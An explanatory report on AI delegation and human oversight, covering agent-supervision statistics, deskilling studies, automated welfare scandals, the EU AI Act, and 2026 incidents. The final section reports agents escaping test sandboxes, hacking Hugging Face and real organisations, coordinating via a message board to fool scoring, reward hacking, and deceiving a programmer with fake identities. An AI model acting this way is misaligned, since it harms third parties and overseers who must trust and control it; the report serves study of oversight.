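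The increase came at about the same time as the release of two new Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it was spread over several months, which doesn't fit a sudden change in the software. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, for example, users have fewer to complain about, and personal conversations make up more of the feedback. The trend is therefore weak evidence that people in general are handing over more of their decisions.

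Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They gave below-average ratings when the transcript showed that they had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

Companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to get an assistant to take over. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made little difference to how common disempowering answers were. Such training may not make the problem worse, but companies can't rely on it to fix the problem.

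### How long agents work and how often people stop them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents, using millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with agents that other businesses had built on Claude. Claude Code usually works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest one in a thousand stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as many new users joined.

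How people supervise an agent shows more about delegation than how long it works, because a faster model can finish the same job sooner with just as much freedom. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users do this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who have completed 750 sessions do it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

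Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interruptions partly support this. In 32 per cent of cases people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17 per cent it was slow, stuck or doing too much. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. And unlike the radiology experiment, the interruption rate can't show what share of mistakes people caught, because nobody knows how many the agent made.

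The change also makes irreversible actions harder to control. Among nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Interrupting the agent comes too late for these actions unless someone sees what it is about to do. A business can require approval for irreversible actions and let the agent do the rest alone.

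A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the actions, with the share falling from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for the most complex. These figures may be too high, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. They may also leave out some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see them.

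Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35 per cent of these stops, it offers the user a choice between approaches. The user still decides, but Claude has written the options, which is agenda control on a small scale. A beginner may not know that Claude has left out an option that an experienced programmer could suggest.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that people approve 93 per cent of agents' requests for permission. Like a low override rate, this figure doesn't show whether people read the requests before approving them. A company could test this by occasionally inserting a request that people should refuse, but that would do no harm if approved, and counting how many people approve it.

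Whether people are handing over more depends on the setting. In Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025, 77 per cent of business uses through the company's programming interface were automated, meaning that people mostly handed over the task instead of working through it with Claude, compared with about 50 per cent in the consumer app. By the January 2026 edition, collaborative use of the app had risen to just over half of conversations, while use through the programming interface was still mostly automated. Organisations therefore seem to delegate whole tasks more readily than individuals do.

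### What it means for Claude to lead research

Anthropic is one of the organisations that delegate most. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

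Suppose a researcher wants to know why training a model has become slower. At AL3, she would tell Claude which tests to run and decide what to try next. At AL4, she would ask it to find and fix the problem, then review the result. At AL5, Claude would detect and fix the slowdown without involving her. Anthropic reports no AL5 work in any area it measured. In Korinek's terms, a system that leads is a delegated agent, because people still set its objectives.

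More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26 per cent at AL4. With so much work at AL3, a modest improvement in Claude could move a lot of it into AL4. The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent may therefore exaggerate how much daily work changed. The index also measures a share of the work, so it doesn't show who chose which research to do.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and it acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Ratings that were consistently too high would inflate both the February and the August figures, so that bias alone is unlikely to explain all of the increase. But outsiders can't check the ratings without access to the records. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own staff's, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says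 Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 that drew on a survey of how the company's staff used its models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The newer index avoids some of these problems by using work records instead of people's estimates of their own productivity, but it relies on Claude to interpret the records.

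#### Who supervises 30,000 agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. A monitoring program checked all their actions before they took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about 21,000, or about 1 in 47,000. Another program reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks. About 50 of these reached a human.

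People saw roughly one in 2,000 of the transcripts that software had flagged as suspicious. The staff who assign the tasks may notice other problems when they read the results. But if the monitoring program misses a problem and the result looks fine, probably nobody will stop it. At this scale, Anthropic has delegated much of the supervision as well as the research.

Claude now produces code at Anthropic faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This supports the competition argument's premise that waiting for a person slows work down. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, produce less code or review less of it, and a company under pressure from rivals has a reason to review less.

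### Counting agents from outside

There is independent data on programming because so much of it happens in public. The Next Web reports that Claude Code makes 2.6 million commits (saved changes to code) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 4.5 per cent of all public commits there. Anyone can repeat such a count without relying on Claude's judgement, but it leaves out private projects, where companies do most of their work.

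Public counts can still mislead. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub, found that the coding tool Cursor labelled almost none of its commits before February 2026, then labelled roughly a million a month. The jump came mostly from the change in labelling, so counting labels alone would wrongly suggest a sudden surge in delegation.

A commit records who wrote a change, but not whether a person understood it before accepting it. Public project histories also record when someone undoes a change, so researchers could compare how often and how quickly people reverse changes made by agents and by humans. That would come closer to measuring control than counting commits does.

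### Whether people can take a task back

The growing delegation in these records becomes a loss of control if people can no longer take the tasks back. Usage records are poor evidence of whether they can, because people who stop using Claude disappear from Anthropic's data, so the data don't show how well they manage without it.

Hospitals have better data on this, because doctors sometimes use an AI system for one patient and not for the next. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures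 to 22.4 per cent of 648. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

All 19 doctors were experienced, and the fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the researchers had not randomly assigned which colonoscopies used AI. Once the software was available, doctors may have used it more for some kinds of patients, leaving a different mix of patients in the unassisted procedures. Detection may also have varied with the season or already been declining.

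Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

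| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

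The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without AI again. If so, a hospital could take the task back after a period of practice. A temporary loss would also count against Park and colleagues' claim that skill loss is irreversible, since their figure for medicine comes from the Polish study.

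Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software and so had little to unlearn. They found no more growths with it than without it. The Polish doctors may have relied on it more. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow doctors who clearly depend on AI, then take it away for several months.

Evidence from longer periods is limited. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, but the experience doctors gained over those years could have masked a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally.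 The study covered only six doctors, but it suggests that AI can teach a skill as well as erode it.

Hospitals can detect when doctors lose skill because they count what doctors find and still do some colonoscopies without AI. A city finance office that lets software draft every budget has no such work to compare. It could have staff draft one department's budget by hand each year, without seeing the software's version, and record how long it took and what they missed.

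## Public agencies that lost control of automated decisions

Welfare agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan automated decisions about people's money years before today's chatbots existed. They made so many false accusations that courts, parliaments or the agencies themselves later had to work out what had gone wrong. These cases show how an institution can behave when its automated decisions are wrong and the people affected have little power to object.

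### Robodebt in Australia

Australians on income support have to report what they earn each fortnight, and the law bases their payment for that fortnight on those earnings. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for past overpayments with an automated system that the media called Robodebt. According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had declared. If nobody explained the difference, the department demanded money.

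Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefits, so she owes nothing. But the system averages her income over the whole year, which gives A$500 a fortnight. It wrongly calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits, and bills her A$2,600.

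Compliance officers already used averaging before the new system. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues from the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, explains that officers used to investigate every case. They asked for payslips, then used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, and averaged only when everything else had failed. The department could manage about 20,000 cases a year this way, whereas the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week. If a manual check takes two hours (another invented figure), the old caseload needed about 24 full-time officers and the new one would have needed more than 1,200, so the scheme could save money only if officers did almost none of this work.

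The recipients had to do it instead. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces much of the overview from the royal commission that investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. The letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Many of the rest had moved house or no longer checked their government accounts. People who didn't respond were given a debt, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

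In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. On 20 February 2015, the social services minister signed a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, a draft for the cabinet said that no new legislation was needed, and left out any mention of averaging. The government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

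#### Three years from alarm to correction

The scheme launched in full in September 2016. By December the media were widely reporting wrong debts, and the main organisation representing Australian welfare services had explained the averaging error to the minister in writing. The scheme continued for almost three more years.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, criticised the system's fairness and usability in April 2017. But he also found that its debts were accurate "based on the information which is available", as Meers and colleagues put it. Almost any calculation could meet that standard, however poor the data. Officials had first given him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, and handed over the 2014 advice only when he pressed them. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

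Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge a debt, repeatedly ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those people's debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed, but an appeal might have settled the law against it. Nobody published the tribunal's first-level decisions, so other people challenging debts could not cite them. In August 2018 an outside law firm also advised, in a draft that was never finalised, that averaging was not permissible.

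Two Federal Court cases ended the practice. In the first, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. The department settled the second case, and on 19 November 2019 the minister announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone.

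By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money and in 2021 settled a class action for a further A$112 million. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The AAP news report *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what the package was supposed to save.

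Investigators disagreed about how much of this was a mistake. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the system was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up". The royal commission, which had more power to obtain documents and question witnesses, reported in 2023 that there had been "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, as quoted in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because better information helps supervisors who have made a mistake but not those who already know about the problem and are hiding it.

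### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials stayed much more involved in individual cases, and the outcome was at least as bad. The Tax and Customs Administration paid parents a childcare allowance and often checked their claims only afterwards. *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" rule. If a signature was missing, or parents had not paid their full share of the costs, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance.

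Suppose a family received €10,000 and should have added €1,000, but paid only €900. Under the all-or-nothing rule, officials reclaimed the full €10,000, which the family had already spent on childcare. A proportionate rule would have required the family to repay about €100. Families with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they faced the largest debts. If officials suspected "malice or gross negligence", they refused a personal repayment plan and required the full sum in 24 monthly instalments, about €417 a month in this example. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their cars or homes.

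No law required the tax authority to reduce an allowance to zero in such cases. In 2009 it asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could. He argued for judging each case on its merits and saw room for a partial allowance, but called the strict option "arguable", and the authority chose it. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation and is the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet left it out, arguing that the benefits office had to run like a machine.

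The tax authority used a model to help choose which applications to check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave each new one a risk score. Officials then examined the selected applications by hand. One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the data protection authority later found that using this indicator was discriminatory.

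That human check did little to protect parents. When officials suspected fraud at a childcare organisation, they stopped the allowance for whole groups of its customers before looking at individual families. In 2015 senior officials noted the "dilemma" of this approach. They assumed, without data, that 80 per cent of the claims affected were wrong and 20 per cent were correct. They planned to raise it with politicians, but the item eventually disappeared from their action list. Officials also rejected about two thirds of requests for a personal repayment plan on grounds of malice or gross negligence, in many cases without a second assessor. A common reason was that a parent had reported late that the childcare had stopped.

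The authority also had a financial reason to find errors. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing the number of benefits it awarded incorrectly. It ran the benefits office on this basis until 2019.

Parents wrote to the social affairs minister in 2013 and 2014. In March 2017, a tax authority employee argued for compensation in a memo that never reached Eric Wiebes, the state secretary responsible. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on several hundred families that August. A month later, Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence of parents suffering unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

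The Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, then reversed its position in October 2019. In December the government introduced proportionate repayments. Parliament had already forced the authority to suspend compulsory collection in cases similar to those the Ombudsman had investigated. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Tens of thousands of parents had faced false accusations of fraud, and social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The total debt is harder to calculate than in Australia, but the first compensation payments indicate its rough size. By November 2021, some 15,000 people had received €30,000 each, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits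 scandal* (2021). These payments totaled €450 million, and thousands of parents were still waiting.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went furthest in removing people from decisions, because its software could find someone guilty of fraud. The agency introduced the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' records, and could spread a worker's earnings over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could record fraud without any official reading the file. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

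Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency issued fraud findings against tens of thousands of people in under two years. It ended the fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants had sued, and later reviewed about 22,000 of them and found that 93 per cent were wrong. Compensation took the better part of a decade. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a settlement of 20 million dollars.

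### How supervision failed

All three agencies treated a missing answer or document as evidence against the citizen. This also hid the errors from the agencies. Suppose an agency sends 100 demands, all of them wrong. If 40 people respond and 20 of them prove their case, the agency withdraws those 20 demands and keeps the other 80 on its books. In its own figures, the system then appears to be right 80 per cent of the time. Any agency that measures accuracy by successful complaints can make this mistake, and the error is larger where people are poor, ill or afraid of officials.

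Savings targets made the agencies less willing to look for errors. The Australian department had promised money that it could raise only by leaving its own officers out of the process, and the Dutch authority had to pay for its extra checks out of the money they recovered. In both agencies, a careful official who cleared a claimant made the target harder to reach. The targets were also unreliable. The Australian department had overestimated the number and size of the debts, and when the online system failed, it had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries.

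Nobody was clearly responsible for the result. In Australia one department ran the system while another handled the policy and the law. In the Netherlands the Ministry of Finance collected the money and the Ministry of Social Affairs wrote the rules. In late 2014 officials told Wiebes that the all-or-nothing rule could ruin families, and he agreed that it should change. He and his staff let the matter drop when officials at Social Affairs did not support the change. Ministers in both countries could say, often truthfully, that they did not know the details.

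Outside supervisors sometimes made things worse. The Australian Ombudsman relied on what the department had told him, and ministers then relied on the Ombudsman. The Dutch tax authority took its strict reading of the law to the Council of State, whose rulings convinced officials that they had no legal alternative. Neither the Ombudsman nor the Council of State worked out independently whether the practice before them was fair or lawful, but their approval made it harder to challenge.

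Legal warnings were easy to ignore because they reached people who wanted a different answer. To address this, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every proposal for a new policy state whether it needs a change in the law, go to the cabinet with the full legal advice, and state whether the government's own solicitor has agreed with that advice. The commission also said departments should finish draft advice within three months or record why they have not.

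The cases differ in how much the software contributed. Robodebt and MiDAS could not have produced so many false accusations without automation. Lawyers and officials created the Dutch rule and were already applying it before the risk model existed. The parliamentary inquiry did not investigate the authority's risk profiles, so its report is weak evidence about what the algorithm added. The model did affect who came under suspicion, which made a harsh rule discriminatory as well.

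#### Limits of the comparison

These systems were too simple to show how advanced AI would behave. Robodebt followed fixed rules, which, according to the royal commission as reported in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, stayed in place until people changed them. It formed no goals and could not have argued for its own continuation. In Korinek's terms, it was somewhere between a tool and a delegated agent with no discretion. The ministers and senior officials who used it never lost the power to switch it off, and the department stopped when the minister decided to.

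People further down lost control. Recipients could not understand their debts because the notices did not explain the calculation, and most had no practical way to refuse the debts. Compliance officers could no longer check a file before the demand went out. Parliament had by law based benefits on fortnightly income, and officials replaced that rule without asking Parliament. An automated system can therefore take a collective decision away from the body entitled to make it while a small group of people stays in charge.

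The cases also don't show how often automated benefit systems go wrong, because inquiries investigate disasters. Many routine automated systems, such as online tax returns, seem to work well. Meers and colleagues point out that tax returns and fortnightly income reports ask people for recent information they expected to need, whereas Robodebt asked former recipients for old payslips without warning.

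The cases ended somewhat encouragingly. Journalists, welfare groups, lawyers and members of parliament got the practices stopped, and courts ordered or approved repayment. The Venice Commission (2021), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found serious failings in all branches of the Dutch government but concluded that "eventually the rule of law mechanisms did work". However, ten years passed between the State Advocate's advice and the end of the all-or-nothing rule, and no court can give a family back the years that a child spent in care. Correction also depended on people outside the agencies being able to reconstruct the decisions, which they could do with an averaging formula but might struggle to do with a model whose outputs nobody can explain.

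Australia has been slow to disclose even simple automated systems. The royal commission recommended that agencies tell the public where they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and make their rules available to experts. Services Australia says that the government accepted the recommendations fully or in principle. But in October 2025, the country's information commissioner checked 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Ten did not mention the subject. One agency stated publicly that it used no AI without human oversight, although a program calculated fees in its online portal. The statement may have been true, because a fee calculator need not count as AI.

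### Article 14 and the duty to keep a human involved

The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. It classifies AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk, but it is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would therefore probably have covered the Dutch risk model, which learned from examples, but not Robodebt, which only applied such rules.

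Article 14 requires that overseers can understand, reject and stop a high-risk system, and it requires stronger safeguards where the risk or the system's autonomy is greater. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefits office, for example, would not comply if it assigned oversight to a junior clerk who is not allowed to cancel a debt.

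Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that duties of this kind can fail even when agencies follow them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that policies require, partly because of automation bias and partly because they override good advice for bad reasons. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt a flawed system, because any error then seems to be the fault of the person who should have caught it. Green proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification before the agency went ahead.

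The Dutch case supports Green's argument. Officials already checked the selected files by hand, but they shared the suspicion reflected in the system's scores, so a rule requiring only such checks would have changed nothing. Under Green's proposal, the tax authority would have been asked for the evidence behind its 80/20 ratio, and it had none.

Australia's experience suggests that even weak oversight may be much better than none. Compliance officers once had to ask an employer for payroll records before claiming a debt, and this step exposed many false debts without requiring exceptional judgment. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the royal commission considered the removal of human intervention a key factor in what went wrong. The Act also imposes duties beyond Article 14. Providers must test accuracy, manage risks and keep records, and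 public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before using most high-risk systems. These duties provide some of the institutional scrutiny Green wants, although the Act does not require public approval or proof that human overseers catch errors.

A benefits office could measure how well its staff catch an automated system's mistakes by mixing test cases with known answers into their normal workload. If the tests showed that staff catch 30 per cent of wrong demands, and the system makes 1,000 wrong demands a month, the office would know that about 700 families a month receive a false demand despite human oversight. It could then decide whether that is acceptable before a court does.

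These duties are not yet in force for most high-risk systems. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Companies and regulators had asked for more time because the technical standards were not ready, and unclear standards could well lead to oversight that exists only on paper. But the delay also lets public agencies install systems for more than another year before anyone can hold them to Article 14.

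### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

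The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so Diella had less legal autonomy than the actor in Korinek's last stage, which it resembles on paper. Rama could change it or switch it off, and it had no vote that could outweigh a human minister's. Its title therefore does not prove that it had power, just as a councillor's right to vote does not prove that she has any. At the announcement, the government did not explain how humans would oversee Diella.

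Diella could still gain real authority over tenders without any change in its legal status. If it scores the bids and officials almost always sign with the company it ranks first, its scores determine who gets the money. If officials write the criteria so that one company is bound to win, the choice is theirs, and the software makes it look impartial. To find out which had happened, a losing company would need to see the criteria, the scores and every later change. It would also need a court or an official with the power to reopen the tender.

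## AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026, and the response

In 2026 AI developers reported that agents had done things nobody had asked for or allowed, whereas the welfare software in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan had done roughly what officials set it up to do. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well they could hack. Another OpenAI agent got into a restricted part of an Australian Medicare website. Models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic entered the systems of three organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, caught an agent trying to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code.

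Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the agents. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers its three cases, and AISI's *Incident Report* covers the British tests. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

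| Case | What the system was permitted to do | What it did | When people found out | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Attack practice targets in a sealed test environment | Reached the internet, took over parts of Hugging Face's systems, copied private code and data | Hugging Face caught the attack by 13 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI stopped the tests, then shut down the main model involved |
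| Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | Research spending on medicines | Used a flaw in the portal to read non-public files | OpenAI by 12 August; the Australian agency on 11 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and worked on securing the portal |
| Anthropic's three cases, from April | Attack fictional companies in a simulation | Broke into three real organisations | Anthropic on 24 July | One model stopped by itself; Anthropic halted its hacking tests |
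| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | Attack a simulated network, with internet access for downloading tools | Tried to plant malicious code in public software and deceive the person in charge of it | AISI on 28 July | The programmer refused the code; AISI ended all runs within about an hour |

### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without direct internet access, but all the agents could install software through a shared internal service.

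Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the weakness they named. Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened next in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found traces of other agents in the shared service, and started leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

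Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. The reasoning they wrote out as they worked shows why they didn't simply submit the answers. They assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. Much of their later activity, including the attack by hundreds of agents on Hugging Face, was meant to find out how the scoring worked and how to fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built a check on how the flags were obtained.

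The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and exploited weaknesses in the platform. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of the system to controlling several groups of machines. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

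### Misconfigured tests and missed warnings

Careless testing explains much of this. In Anthropic's three cases, its model Claude had instructions stating that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company instead and extracted passwords and several hundred rows of data.

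OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models did almost the same thing in a test run by Irregular. Again, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the model broke into the real site. Models from two companies behaved alike in Irregular's faulty setup, which is good evidence that the setup was an important cause.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It says this was an acceptable risk with earlier models, but that it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It had no dedicated system for monitoring the test in real time. A general security system detected unusual data leaving the network.

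OpenAI missed more warnings than the others. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were doing both, but the staff on call advised that the test need not be stopped. By 4 July, the agents had overloaded the shared service until it failed. Investigators found that agents had taken control of the service, so they rebuilt it and blocked the weakness. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

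In OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Staff had treated the agents' behaviour as a fault in the software around them. As at the Dutch tax authority, people inside the organisation had the relevant facts, but these did not reach anyone who would act on them.

### Pursuing a task beyond its limits

Misconfiguration explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not everything they did there. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four test runs. In each run, its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but the model never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

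Another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. It had correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if it was on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third, newer model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

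Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the early stages, when Claude had little reason to doubt that everything was simulated. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after the evidence had changed. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged by the newest model's behaviour but notes that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

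AISI's tests provide stronger evidence that the setup was not the only cause. An agent invented several identities and used them to press a programmer to approve malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive people. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went out of bounds, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed to complete the task as intended.

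AISI's agents did so in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). The difference between the models may be smaller than it looks, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Anthropic's review of its own tests found only 6 such runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's rate was probably higher because it gave its agents access to the open internet and a hard problem. None of these figures measures how often an agent in an ordinary office would do something similar.

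OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, so the training reinforced this behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking, when a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI found that such cheating, and attempts to probe the surrounding systems, became more common as it trained the main model in the attack. The company had also trained this model to be especially persistent.

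Impossible tasks brought the habit out. Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

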